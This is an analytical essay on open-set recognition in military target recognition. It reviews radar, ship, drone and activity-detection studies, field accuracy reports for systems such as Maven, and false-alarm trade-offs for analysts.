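Automatic target recognition (ATR) engineers worked on this problem under the name "confuser rejection" before they called it open-set recognition. *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection* (Flynn, Ebersole and Zelnio, 2025) reports that Casasent and Nehemiah tested confuser rejection on MSTAR in 2006 with correlation filters, which match an image against a template of the target. *Open-Set Automatic Target Recognition* (Safaei, VS and colleagues, 2022) overlooks this history when it claims to be the first work on open-set classification for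 ATR.

### How much the background gives away

Researchers have known since 2004 about a flaw in the MSTAR dataset that often lets a network identify a vehicle from the ground around it. Shaya blanked out the central 96 by 96 pixels of each 128-by-128 chip in both training and testing, leaving only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. The network still identified the vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

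The details of the collection that might explain this are not public. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) identifies one cue, the brightness of the vehicle relative to the surrounding ground, which is similar in the training and test images. When the researchers removed that cue, large networks still overfitted to the texture of the ground.

Networks still rely on the background, even with newer data and newer models. ATRNet-STAR, a much larger collection, shows 40 civilian vehicle models in five kinds of surroundings. Shaya's network scored 63.3% on the collection's standard test with the vehicle blanked out, while guessing would give 2.5%. A network pre-trained on about 180,000 radar images relied on the background even more. On MSTAR, it matched Shaya's network at 99.1% on full chips and still scored 79.2% with the vehicle removed.

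The ground around a vehicle could distort rejection results in either direction. A held-out vehicle on slightly unusual ground might be rejected because of the ground, which would make a method look better than it is. If the ground matches that of a known vehicle, the held-out vehicle may look more familiar than it would from its shape alone. Repeating a rejection test with the vehicles blanked out would show how much the ground contributes, but the main MSTAR rejection studies did not do this.

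### Inkawhich's test with 25 images per vehicle

The most informative of these studies, AFRL's *A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Inkawhich, 2023), examines what a developer can do with only a handful of labelled images of each vehicle. Inkawhich first trained a network without labels on about 100,000 radar chips from public collections. About 90% showed ships, and none showed an MSTAR vehicle. The network learned to give similar features to two altered versions of the same chip. He then froze the network and trained a small classifier on its features, using one to 25 labelled images per vehicle.

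The rejection test averaged results over 250 runs, each with seven MSTAR types picked at random as known and the other three held out. Inkawhich compared an ordinary classifier with one that also received outlier exposure, which penalises confidence on stand-in images during training. He reused the 100,000 unlabelled chips as stand-ins, so the method needed no extra data. To score familiarity, he divided all the logits by 100, applied softmax and took the largest share.

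Besides the held-out vehicles, the test included random noise, handwritten digits and simulated radar images of vehicles. The table gives AUROC, with 25 images per known vehicle except in the last column.

| Unknown images | Ordinary classifier | Outlier exposure | Outlier exposure, one image per vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out MSTAR vehicles | 81.7% | 84.0% | 56.0% |
| Simulated vehicles on roads | 68.3% | 97.3% | 93.2% |
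| Simulated vehicles on grass | 52.5% | 87.2% | 87.9% |
| Random noise | 21.3% | 99.5% | 98.5% |
| Handwritten digits | 22.2% | 95.8% | 94.1% |

On digits, the ordinary classifier does far worse than the 50% expected from guessing. In about 78% of pairs, it rated the digit as more familiar than a real image of a known vehicle. Being able to reject lookalikes therefore does not guarantee that a classifier can reject nonsense. Inkawhich calls the result surprising and leaves it for later study. It may be related to a finding by Hein and colleagues that a network's confidence can grow as inputs move away from the training data.

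Outlier exposure almost completely fixed the handling of nonsense inputs but added only 2.3 points on held-out vehicles. Earlier work on stand-ins would predict this, since a classifier can learn to reject ships and still mistake an unfamiliar armoured vehicle for a tank. Adding labelled images of the known vehicles helped much more, raising AUROC on held-out vehicles from 56.0% with one image per type to 84.0% with 25. The test stopped at 25 images per type, but MSTAR has hundreds, so a fully trained classifier might do better.

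If the scores of known and unknown vehicles followed bell curves of equal width, a method with an AUROC of 84.0% would accept about 59% of unknown vehicles at a threshold that accepted 95% of known ones.

The two rows for simulated vehicles also suggest that the background may affect rejection. The ATRNet-STAR paper describes MSTAR's surroundings as a single grass field, and simulated vehicles on grass were ten points harder to reject than those on roads. The ground may well explain part of that gap, which would mean that the classifier rejected some vehicles partly because they were on roads.

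### A familiar vehicle from a new angle

Inkawhich then asked whether one system could name known vehicles in both ordinary and changed conditions and still reject unlisted ones. He compared the familiarity scores of known vehicles seen from 15° (close to the training angle of 17°), known vehicles seen from 30°, and held-out vehicles.

The known vehicles scored clearly higher than the held-out ones at 15°, but at 30° they scored about the same as the held-out ones, because a vehicle's radar echoes change considerably with the angle. A threshold strict enough to reject most held-out vehicles would therefore also reject most known vehicles at 30°. Inkawhich concludes that this design cannot meet all three aims. He suspects that the conflict is worse when training images are scarce, because held-out vehicles are then harder to detect.

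Shaya found a related problem in classifiers that cannot answer "unknown". In one test on ATRNet-STAR, 30 vehicle models had training images at both 15° and 60°, while ten had them only at 15°. The network correctly identified 9.0% of the 60° images of those ten, compared with 22.4% when no vehicle model had training images at 60°. It mislabeled 89.5% of these images as one of the other 30 models, apparently because it had learned to associate 60° images with those 30. Shaya calls these errors confident identifications but reports no confidence scores, so it is unclear whether a rejection threshold would have caught them.

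The radar operator knows the angle from which an image was taken. Shaya suggests comparing it with the angle of the nearest training image for each candidate vehicle, and passing the image to an analyst when the gap is large. This would flag listed vehicles seen from angles that the training images cover poorly, but it would not help with an unlisted vehicle seen from a well-covered angle.

### Training against known confusers

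Developers who know some likely lookalikes can include them in training. Flynn and colleagues, who also work with AFRL, divided their vehicles into ten mission targets, which the system must name; three in-library confusers, which appear in training without their names; and out-of-library confusers, which appear only in the test.

Their data set, SAMPLE+, combines measured radar images with synthetic ones that software calculates from 3D models of the vehicles. Synthetic images are much cheaper but not quite realistic. The researchers trained networks on the synthetic images plus between 0 and 250 measured ones, or at most about 19 per vehicle. They used the Objectosphere loss, with the in-library confusers as stand-ins, and took the strength of the network's response as the familiarity score. They also combined 25 networks that differed only in their random starting weights, either by averaging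 the outputs or by training another small network to weigh them.

| | AUROC | Accuracy on mission targets | Accuracy with confusers included |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network, synthetic images only | 82.3% | 43.2% | 41.2% |
| 25 networks averaged, synthetic images only | 79.7% | 35.2% | 31.6% |
| One network, 250 measured images added | 91.2% | 86.2% | 71.0% |
| 25 networks averaged, 250 measured images added | 95.2% | 92.2% | 74.0% |

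Adding the 250 measured images helped more than adding 24 networks. With synthetic images alone, the average of 25 networks did worse than the single network, although the paper describes ensembling as good for AUROC regardless of the amount of measured data. Networks that learn the same false patterns from unrealistic images tend to make the same mistakes, which averaging cannot remove.

The combined networks' AUROC of 95.2% is the highest in these radar studies for rejecting real vehicles, as opposed to simulated ones or noise. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, a threshold that kept 95% of mission targets would let through about 24% of confusers. The test images also include in-library confusers, whose types the networks had seen in training. The AUROC seems to count these together with the unseen types, so it may overstate how well the networks reject unseen types.

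The last column, which counts "unknown" as the right answer for a confuser, is closer to what a user would experience. Accuracy by this measure was only 74.0%, or 76.3% with the trained weighting. Flynn and colleagues attribute much of the shortfall to confusers that the system misidentified as one of two particular mission targets. A user would find the system reliable on the other eight targets but would get false alarms for these two.

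### The choice of vehicles to hold out

Lee and Kim (2024), in *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery*, show that how well a method detects unknown vehicles depends heavily on which types are held out. They trained a network on five MSTAR types (the howitzer, the BMP-2, the BRDM-2 and the two BTR carriers) and held out the other five as unknowns. The largest softmax probability separated the two groups fairly well. They then swapped the groups, training on the bulldozer, the two tanks, the truck and the anti-aircraft gun. The separation became much worse, although the dataset, the type of network and the score were the same.

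One possible reason is that the first network had to learn fine details to tell a BTR-60 from a BTR-70, and those details also helped it detect unknown objects. A bulldozer and a truck differ so much that cruder features may be enough to tell them apart. A developer who had run only the first test would have seen a good result and trusted the method too much. Lee and Kim add that developers usually tune the threshold on a few sample unknowns, and that the threshold becomes less accurate as new kinds of unknown appear.

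Safaei and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University and the US Army Research Laboratory used ordinary and thermal camera images of eight types of military and civilian vehicles. They treated five types as known and held out the other three, chosen at random. Their method gives each known type its own yes-or-no classifier. When the main classifier names a vehicle, the yes-or-no classifier for that type has to confirm it.

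At 1,000 metres the method reached an AUROC of 98.6% on ordinary images and 96.3% on thermal ones. At 3,000 metres, where the vehicles are smaller in the image, it fell to 92.0% and 87.5%. The standard deviation between runs with different held-out types was seven to nine points at the longer distance, which is larger than the method's advantage over existing methods. With all distances combined, the method scored 94.9% on ordinary images against 94.7% for the plain softmax score, though the paper claims a considerable margin. The gain in accuracy is more convincing, at 86.3% against 81.1% when "unknown" counts as a sixth class.

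### Ships

In an early study, *Identifying novel vessel classes with OOD methods*, Ward, Borden and colleagues (2021) used synthetic overhead images to examine how a classifier handles rare vessel classes. *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification*, by Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues (2026), uses real radar images and covers more methods. The researchers took cargo ships, tankers and fishing vessels from two collections, FUSARShip (resolution about 1.5 metres) and OpenSARShip (about 20 metres), and held out one ship type at a time. They tried six pre-trained networks with several familiarity scores. The table gives the AUROC of the best network for each score.

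| Held-out type | Collection | Largest softmax share | Distance to nearest class centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cargo | FUSARShip | 62.9% | 59.6% |
| Fishing | FUSARShip | 42.1% | 66.3% |
| Tanker | FUSARShip | 42.5% | 87.9% |
| Cargo | OpenSARShip | 45.8% | 57.9% |
| Fishing | OpenSARShip | 75.0% | 82.9% |
| Tanker | OpenSARShip | 58.4% | 48.0% |

The distance score did best with tankers in one collection but worse than guessing with tankers in the other. Differences in image sharpness do not explain this, since fishing vessels were easier to reject in the collection with coarser images. These figures are optimistic, because the best network differs from cell to cell and a navy would have to choose one before knowing which ships would appear. Another score, which measures how much the classifier's answers vary over ten runs with random parts of it switched off, stayed between 49% and 52% in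 all six cases.

Classifiers that were accurate on known classes were not necessarily good at rejecting unknown ones. When cargo ships were held out of training on the FUSARShip dataset, the strongest classifier distinguished tankers from fishing vessels with 97.2% accuracy, but no combination of network and rejection score exceeded 62.9% at detecting the cargo ships. This fits poorly with the results of Vaze and colleagues, who found that the two abilities were closely linked on photographs.

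None of the three types is a warship. The OSR-ViT benchmark has finer ship classes, which are closer to a naval problem, but its ship images are optical.

### Drones

The best figures come from systems that identify drones by their radio signals. In *Multi-Domain Supervised Contrastive Learning for UAV Radio-Frequency Open-Set Recognition*, Gao, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used recordings of 24 drones and flight controllers, plus background radio noise as a separate class. With 20 classes known and five held out, their system marked 96.1% of the unknown signals as unknown and named 95.1% of the known ones correctly. It generates artificial signals near the edges of the known classes as stand-ins for unknown ones, then applies a version of OpenMax.

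Radio is probably an easier case than radar imagery, because each type of drone transmits in its own pattern, but it does not work on a drone that transmits nothing. The recording conditions were also favourable. The researchers used only recordings made indoors, five metres from the receiver, or nearby outdoors, because many signals from further away were too weak to train on.

Without the step that removes noise from the signals, the system recognised only 65.0% of the unknown ones, while its accuracy on known drones barely changed, at 94.6%. A team that monitored only the accuracy on known drones would therefore miss the drop in rejection performance. Results also depended heavily on how well the rejection method suited the network. When Gao and colleagues replaced their rejection step with one from another published system, the same network design recognised none of the unknown signals.

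The choice of makers does not seem to explain the system's result on the held-out classes. The Chinese maker DJI produces 15 of the 20 known classes but only one of the five unknown ones, the Phantom 3. This difference could have made the unknown classes easier to detect, but the system also flagged 97.6% of the signals from the Phantom 3.

Liu, Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Learning-Based Open-Set Classification of Unknown UAVs via RF Signal Semantics*, set the rejection threshold without any examples of unknown drones. For each of 18 known types, they measured how far the training signals lay from the class centre and set the threshold three standard deviations above the average distance. They report that the system rejected signals from six held-out types, but give no rejection rate.

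Results for radar are much less encouraging. Spinning rotor blades shift the frequency of the echo in a repeating pattern, called micro-Doppler, that depends on the number, length and speed of the blades. *Physics-Informed Generative Augmentation for Open-Set UAV Classification via 5G Micro-Doppler* (Kulhandjian and Aslanyan, 2026) simulated these echoes for a receiver that picks up reflected 5G phone signals. The known classes were two DJI quadcopters, a fixed-wing drone and a bird; the unknown ones were a racing drone and a six-rotor DJI model. The best version classified 91.1% of known objects correctly but separated known from unknown with an AUROC of only 55.7%. Other ways of preparing the training data gave AUROCs of 45% to 51%.

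The paper puts more weight on the system's ability to sort the unknown drones into the two types almost perfectly once somebody has separated them from the known classes. This is useful, but an AUROC of 55.7% means the system can barely separate them by itself.

Rejection has worked better on range profiles, another kind of radar data that plots the strength of the echo against distance. In the *JointHRRP-Net* study, OpenMax reached an AUROC of 90.5% on these profiles.

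### Chips with the object already found

Nearly all these tests start with an object that somebody has already found. MSTAR vehicles sit in the middle of their image chips, and Safaei and colleagues cropped each vehicle using the data set's own box. In the field, a detector has to find the vehicle first, and its crop may cut off a gun barrel or include half of the next vehicle. A rejection score that works on accurate crops could treat a badly cropped T-72 as unknown. The AUROC figures for vehicles also leave out any unlisted vehicle that the detector would miss.

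Meucci, Ghio and colleagues (2022), in *Radar target recognition based on open set YOLO*, trained and tested a YOLO detector on radar images generated from MSTAR, with both known and unknown vehicles. Two new post-processing methods let the trained detector mark vehicles as unknown without a redesign or a background class. This is a step closer to real use because the detector both finds vehicles and rejects unknown ones, but the generated images still have MSTAR's small set of vehicles and ground that can give away a vehicle's class.

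## New objects, familiar objects in new conditions, and the cost of false alarms

A rocket launcher outside the label set and a snow-covered tank inside it can get the same familiarity score. If both score 0.4, a rejection threshold of 0.5 marks both as "unknown", while a threshold of 0.3 gives each a listed name. The operator wants the system to flag the launcher for someone to examine, because no class on the list fits it, but to label the tank as a tank. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2023) makes the same point about self-driving vehicles, which should still recognise a car in snow but should reject a deer if their training included no deer.

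This conflict appeared in Inkawhich's radar classifier, which scored known vehicles seen from a new angle about as low as unlisted ones. Common tests tend to hide the problem. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) found that benchmarks either left out known classes in new conditions or counted them as unknown, so a method could do well by rejecting anything with an unusual style. The best methods of the time did much worse when the test included known classes in new conditions and required that they be accepted.

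### Field reports of accuracy in new conditions

The public accuracy figures for military systems mostly concern listed objects in unfamiliar conditions. They provide little evidence about objects missing from the list.

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, the Air Force's assistant deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program started with data from a sensor searching for one surface-to-surface missile from a slanting angle. It then had to find several missiles in data from a second sensor almost directly above. Simpson said the program was right about 25% of the time but "confident that it was right 90 percent of the time".

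Both sensors were used to look for missiles, so a missing class is an unlikely explanation. Simpson blamed the training data. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the result doesn't show which change lowered the accuracy. Military Times later described the 25% as accuracy in real conditions, but Defense One described a test.

If the 90% was the program's average confidence, accurate scores would have meant about ten errors in every 100 answers, but the program made about 75. A rejection threshold would have caught few of them. New conditions can therefore cause confident mistakes as well as false alarms.

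Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time in tests, compared with 84% for analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of that report by the education company DeepLearning.AI, adds that the training data emphasised deserts and that accuracy fell elsewhere. US officials told Bloomberg that even in desert terrain, accuracy could drop below 30% when the weather abruptly changes the landscape, according to The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026).

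Manson's book has the clearest comparison between places. *Point, click, destroy* recounts that models with a 70% success rate in Afghanistan dropped to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. Manson told The Wire China that the objects in the Philippines also differed, so unfamiliar object types may explain part of the drop. In Ukraine, detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%, then began to recover after the suppliers retrained their algorithms on new images.

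Snow caused some of the trouble in Ukraine. The algorithms also couldn't distinguish intact tanks from tanks with their turrets blown off, which made them useless for assessing damage. That failure has more to do with the label set, since a detector with only a "tank" label cannot report that a tank has been destroyed.

None of these accounts defines accuracy. A missed tank, a box drawn around a rock and a truck labelled "tank" are different errors, and the 60% and 70% figures may be based on different ways of counting them. Manson also said that Maven's developers struggled to test accuracy, partly because they had no baseline for human performance.

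Newer figures are scarce. NGA says it is improving Maven's models to meet or exceed human performance, but its public page gives no number. In Defense One's *AI is helping the Pentagon go from finding targets to predicting threats* (2025), NGA's director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, said the time between an object appearing and being detected had fallen by 80%. That figure measures speed. Manson said in 2026 that accuracy on Chinese vessels was still lower than anyone would want. On a boat with a single camera, one drop of spray can interrupt tracking.

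### What the common scores measure

Li and colleagues argue that no adjustment to the usual familiarity scores will reliably separate the launcher from the snow-covered tank, because these scores don't measure the probability that an object belongs to a new class. Scores based on confidence measure doubt about which listed label is right, and scores based on distance measure how unusual an object's features are.

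They stress that the task is not inherently hard. Dogs look nothing like trucks, but training a model only on cars and trucks does not require it to learn the difference.

In their experiments with 14 networks trained on ImageNet, confidence-based scores accepted more than 60% of unknown images on average, at a threshold that kept 95% of known ones. ImageNet photographs that showed several objects also got low confidence, because more than one label was right. The scores separated these known images from unknown ones with an AUROC of only about 60%. An image of a tank parked against a truck could get low confidence for the same reason.

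Estimating how common an input is among known objects doesn't solve this either. Li and colleagues illustrate the problem with a single measurement that averages 0 for known objects and 2 for unknown ones, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. Readings of 2 and −2 are equally rare among known objects. But a reading of 2 is about 7.4 times as common among unknown objects as among known ones, while −2 is about 400 times as common among known ones. A score calculated only from known objects can't use that difference.

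They also tested several proposed remedies. Outlier exposure improved the detection of most new classes, but it cut accuracy on known classes in changed conditions by more than 10%. A classifier trained this way could flag the launcher more reliably but name the tank in snow less reliably. An extra class for unknown objects helped only when its training examples resembled the unknown objects in the test. A model trained with keyboards and porcupines as known classes, and cups and skyscrapers as unknown examples, detected bottles and cans as unknown but had trouble with hamsters and mice.

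Performance improved slowly with model size. Even with features from a very large version of DINOv2, a classifier trained on both known and unknown images fell more than five points short of a perfect AUROC on a difficult test.

Other research offers partial answers, though much of it predates this critique. *COOkeD* (2025) defines the task as finding only new classes, so a known class in new conditions still counts as known. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) provides test images that differ from ImageNet in class, with as little change in conditions as possible. Separating new classes from new conditions makes tests fairer, but it doesn't give a classifier features it never learned. The AUROC of about 60% came from a test on ImageNet-OOD.

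Developers could also measure the two kinds of change separately. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* proposes one detector that flags a new category, such as a bicycle, and another that warns when night-time conditions are likely to degrade performance. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) tries to distinguish kinds of change within each type, since a noisy image and a foggy one may need different remedies. *Towards Effective Semantic OOD Detection in Unseen Domains* (2023) generates training images that keep an object's category but vary its appearance, which for a tank might mean adding snow or dust. This should help with variations the generator can produce, but those probably don't include a shell welded over the turret.

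Unlike benchmark designers, a force can also train its classifier on every unlisted vehicle it has pictures of. *The Best of Both Worlds* (2024) explains that standard tests forbid any overlap between the unknown objects used in training and those in the test, because the problem would otherwise be trivial. Li and colleagues accept that a class for "anything else" is the most natural remedy, but only if its examples represent the objects that will turn up.

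The critique is a convincing case against trusting these scores in general, but even an imperfect score can help an analyst notice unknown objects. Whether that is worth the analyst's time depends largely on how rare the unknown objects are.

### How many flags are real

Suppose a system makes 100,000 detections a day, and 100 of them are of unknown types. A threshold that accepts 95% of the 99,900 known objects wrongly flags the other 4,995 as unknown. If it also catches 60 of the 100 unknown objects, analysts receive 5,055 flags, of which about 1.2% are for unknown objects. At 30 seconds per flag, checking them all takes 42 hours, or about 42 minutes for each unknown object found.

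The next table keeps the same threshold and changes only the number of unknown objects.

| Unknown objects per 100,000 detections | Known objects wrongly flagged | Unknown objects caught | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5,000 | 6 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 4,995 | 60 | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 4,950 | 600 | 10.8% |
| 10,000 | 4,500 | 6,000 | 57.1% |

The same system could be a nuisance on a quiet border and valuable against an army with a lot of unlisted equipment.

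Developers can't know in advance how many unknown objects will appear, but they can choose the threshold. The table below again uses 100 unknown objects and assumes that scores for known and unknown objects follow bell curves of equal width. Under this assumption, catching 60% of unknown objects while keeping 95% of known ones corresponds to an AUROC of about 91%, near the top of the range for military vehicles.

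| Known objects kept | Known objects wrongly flagged | Unknown objects caught | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9,990 | 73 | 0.7% |
| 95% | 4,995 | 60 | 1.2% |
| 99% | 999 | 33 | 3.2% |
| 99.9% | 100 | 12 | 10.7% |

Each additional unknown object takes more checking time to find than the one before. Moving from 99% to 95% catches 27 more unknown objects and adds 4,023 flags, or about 75 minutes of checking per extra object. Moving from 95% to 90% catches only 13 more, and each takes over three hours of checking. That may be well worth the time for a new air-defence launcher, but most unlisted objects will be of little military interest, such as tractors.

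Snow can give analysts too many wrong flags to check, even when no new equipment appears. If the share of known objects that score below the threshold rises from 5% to 30%, there are 29,970 wrong flags and only 0.2% of all flags are real. In the worst case, known objects score no higher than unknown ones, and the threshold flags 60% of both. That produces 59,940 wrong flags and 60 real ones. One flag in 1,000 is then real, the same rate as among all detections, so checking flagged detections is no better than checking detections at random.

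A sudden jump in flags is useful information. If the daily total goes from 5,000 to 30,000 overnight, the weather or a faulty sensor is a much more likely cause than 25,000 new vehicles. If the cause is snow and a model trained on snow exists, the operator can switch to it instead of sending every object for review.

False alarms also leave known objects unnamed. If 2,000 of the day's detections are tanks, a 5% rejection rate removes about 100 of them from the tank count. Showing the closest listed class beside the flag, as in "unknown, most like a tank", would keep the classifier's best guess, but it might also steer an analyst towards the wrong name.

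All this comes on top of the system's ordinary errors. According to *Point, click, destroy*, Maven still produced ten incorrect detections per square kilometre assessed long after its deployment in Ukraine. At that rate, an area of ten kilometres by ten would yield 1,000 incorrect detections, not counting anything the system marked "unknown".

### Grouping flags and adding a second sensor

Software can group similar-looking flags so that an analyst checks a few examples from each group. If the 4,995 wrong flags form groups of 20 on average and the 60 real ones form groups of ten, the analyst reviews about 256 groups, six of them real. Grouping therefore cuts the number of decisions by 95%, though nearly 98% of the groups are still false alarms. Grouping by location also helps, since a truck that sits under a tarpaulin for a week needs one check rather than one per image.

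The main danger is that new objects get grouped with familiar ones. If five shelled tanks end up in a group with 200 snow-covered trucks, an analyst who opens three images at random has only a 7% chance of seeing one of the tanks. Kulhandjian and Aslanyan sorted unknown drones by type almost perfectly, but only after the known ones had already been removed. Here, known objects make up almost 99% of the flags.

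A second sensor can reduce the number of wrong flags much further. The table assumes that this sensor performs as well as the first, wrongly flagging 5% of known objects and catching 60% of unknown ones.

| Rule | Known objects wrongly flagged | Unknown objects caught | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 4,995 | 60 | 1.2% |
| Both must flag, independent errors | 250 | 36 | 12.6% |
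| Both must flag, second repeats 40% of the first's wrong flags | 1,998 | 36 | 1.8% |
| Either may flag, independent errors | 9,740 | 84 | 0.9% |

If the sensors' errors are independent, requiring both sensors to agree cuts checking from 42 hours to about two and a half, but it misses 24 of the 60 unknown objects. Most of the benefit disappears if the same conditions confuse both sensors. Two cameras in the same snow will probably share many errors, whereas a camera and a radar should share fewer because they respond to different properties of the vehicle. Developers need to measure this overlap on real data before relying on the improvement.

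Analysts already check more than one source when a target matters. Whitworth told Defense One that distinguishing combatants from non-combatants takes "layers" of data and that his agency always looks for corroboration. CSIS reports that US Central Command's version of the Maven Smart System used 179 data sources in 2024, but few of them are likely to show the same vehicle at the same moment. If a radar satellite passes three hours after the drone and finds an empty field, the vehicle may have driven off, so the software shouldn't treat the empty field as a reason to drop the flag.

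## New tactics and activities that no class describes

An army can surprise its opponent without new equipment. Suppose the five-class detector gains a sixth class, "motorcycle", and 12 motorcycles carrying two soldiers each race towards a defended tree line. The detector correctly boxes and labels all 12 motorcycles and all 24 people. Its output is 36 boxes, each with a class, a score and a position, but it does not identify the assault because it has no class for one.

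The detector would give the same labels to 24 farm workers riding home. The two scenes differ in the riders' spacing, direction and purpose. Developers can calculate spacing and direction, but not purpose, directly from the positions and times of the boxes. They could add a rule such as "alert if ten motorcycles cross the same field within a minute", but only someone who already knows the tactic would write that rule, and it would miss the next new tactic. Rejection methods don't help either, because they score each object separately and every object here is familiar.

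### Changing assaults in Ukraine

Russian forces once relied on artillery and tanks, but by August 2026 they relied on glide bombs and infiltrators, according to Axe (2026), in *Glide bomb then infiltrate. This is Russia's new way of war*. A month later Terajima (2026), in *No tanks, lone soldiers*, reported that drones on both sides had made tanks a rare sight and that Russia was sending soldiers forward alone. In October a Ukrainian brigade said it had repelled the year's largest motorised assault near Pokrovsk. A still from its video, in Militarnyi's *155th Mechanized Brigade Repelled Largest Motorized Assault of Year Near Pokrovsk* (2026), shows Russian soldiers on motorcycles shortly before Ukrainian drones hit them.

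Ukraine has also changed its methods. In *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, Axe (2026) reports that Ukraine sent 28 armed ground robots against Russian lines without any soldiers, and that Russian drones defeated them.

These accounts document the tactics but do not show how detectors handle them. Ukrainian drones reached the motorcyclists, but human pilots may have spotted the riders on video. The published scores for Maven in Ukraine concern objects rather than tactics.

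Any account of how a detector would have labelled these assaults is therefore inference. A lone soldier is easy to label, since "person" is correct. But if 30 soldiers separately cross a front several kilometres wide over a day, the detector may produce 30 correct "person" boxes, and an analyst has to work out that they belong to one operation. The robots may have no class at all, and software that estimated the size of an attack by counting people would put the robot assault at zero.

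### Lists of activities

Activity recognition applies the closed label set to events in video. People label clips with actions from a list, and a model trained on those clips searches new video for the same actions. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests such systems in its Activities in Extended Video (ActEV) evaluations, which began in 2018 with sponsorship from IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services.

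*ActEV 2021 Sequestered Data Leaderboard (SDL) Evaluation Plan* (Lee, Fiscus and colleagues, 2021) lists 37 activities, which NIST defines by a name, a description, and rules for when each begins and ends. Opening a car boot, for example, begins when the lid starts to move and ends when it stops. The list also includes getting into a vehicle, talking on a phone, abandoning a package and a vehicle turning left, but none of the 37 activities describes a group moving together.

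Much of the footage comes from the MEVA dataset. According to Cha's *Activity Detection in Untrimmed Surveillance Videos* (2021), about 100 actors performed scripted scenes for three weeks at a US training site, producing 9,300 hours of video. NIST provides labels for only 160 of those hours. The paper *MEVA* (2020) describes the dataset as very difficult compared with similar ones.

Activity labels can distinguish events that object labels cannot. Kim, Zhang and colleagues point out in *SAFER* that getting into a car and getting out of it involve the same person, car and door, and differ only in the order of events. Their system builds each activity from detectable parts and the relations between them, so a user can define a new activity without training a model on examples of it. At the looser of two false-alarm settings, it missed 18% of people entering vehicles, compared with 58% for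 a conventional network. It did worse than that network on people opening a boot, missing 82% compared with 41%. Someone still has to think of the new activity and define it, and the system needs a detector for every part.

The list of objects also limits which activities a conventional system can find. Yu, Qian and colleagues (2022), in *Argus++*, describe a leading ActEV system from Carnegie Mellon University that works in four steps:

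1. An object detector looks for people, vehicles and traffic lights in every eighth frame, and tracking software links the boxes over time.
2. The software cuts overlapping clips around the tracked objects. Each clip is 64 frames long, or about two seconds at 30 frames a second.
3. It discards clips with too little movement.
4. A recognition model gives each remaining clip a separate score for every listed activity, and the software merges duplicate detections.

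An object that the detector misses or filters out never gets a clip of its own. Cha's system, also from Carnegie Mellon, kept only boxes labelled as a person, car, truck, bus or train, so a motorcycle would get a clip only if its rider was labelled as a person, and an unfamiliar ground robot might get none. A two-second clip is also too short for even a perfect recognition model to identify infiltration that takes a day.

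Systems like these also depend on the "person" class to detect people who behave unexpectedly. According to the military news site Task & Purpose, Paul Scharre's *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) describes a DARPA trial in which a system trained on people walking failed to detect any of eight Marines who moved differently or looked different.

### The surprise activities test

In 2020 NIST added a test on activities it kept secret from the developers. Each team submitted finished software to NIST, which ran it on its own computers and only then gave it the name of each surprise activity, a written description and at least one example clip. The software had up to ten hours to train itself, without human help, before it searched video from sites the developers had not seen.

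The main score, nAUDC, is the share of activity instances that a system misses, averaged over a range of false-alarm settings. At the loosest setting, the system is allowed to report an activity for up to 20% of the time when it isn't happening. A perfect system scores 0, and one that reports nothing scores 1.

Results from the University of Maryland allow a rough comparison. Yu and colleagues list its score on the 37 known activities as 0.263 at the familiar site and 0.390 at unfamiliar ones. *Self-Denoising Neural Networks for Few Shot Learning* (Schwarcz, Rambhatla and Chellappa, 2021) reports that a version of the Maryland system scored 0.691 on the surprise activities and a simpler version scored 0.745. The score therefore rose by 0.127 at new sites and by another 0.301, to 0.691, on surprise activities.

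This comparison has weaknesses. The Maryland entries were not identical, and the surprise activities may have been harder to recognise. The best surprise score may also have been lower than Maryland's. In July 2021, Cha's system ranked first on the surprise leaderboard for missed detections and second on nAUDC. It averaged the features of the example clips and searched for clips with similar features, with no further training on the new activities.

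The test measured how well a system learns a new activity after someone has named it. A system that ignored every unrequested activity would lose no points. The soldiers facing the first motorcycle assault had no example clip to submit, so the scores on surprise activities are better evidence of how a system would handle the second assault than the first. The plan for the 2024 ActEV round (NIST, 2024) covers only 20 predefined activities.

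### Modelling what is normal

Anomaly detection does not need a name or an example of the new activity. Developers record a period of ordinary movement, measure some features of it, and have the software flag large departures. In its simplest form, the score is:

anomaly score = |new value − normal average| / normal standard deviation

Suppose a camera watches a road where an average of four motorcycles pass each hour, with a standard deviation of two. An hour with 12 motorcycles is four standard deviations above the average, which is high enough to flag under most rules, even if no one described a motorcycle assault in advance.

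The choice of features still limits what the software can detect, much as a fixed set of labels does. If the software counts all vehicles together, with an average of 60 an hour and a standard deviation of ten, the eight extra motorcycles raise the total to 68 and the score is only 0.8. If it measures speed but not direction, it cannot distinguish an advance from a retreat. Neural networks can learn their features from video instead of using ones people chose, but they can still miss a change that those features do not capture.

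The period that developers treat as normal matters just as much. If they collect new data during a month of frequent motorcycle assaults, the average may rise to seven motorcycles an hour and the standard deviation to four. The same 12 motorcycles then score 1.25, and the software treats an assault as ordinary traffic.

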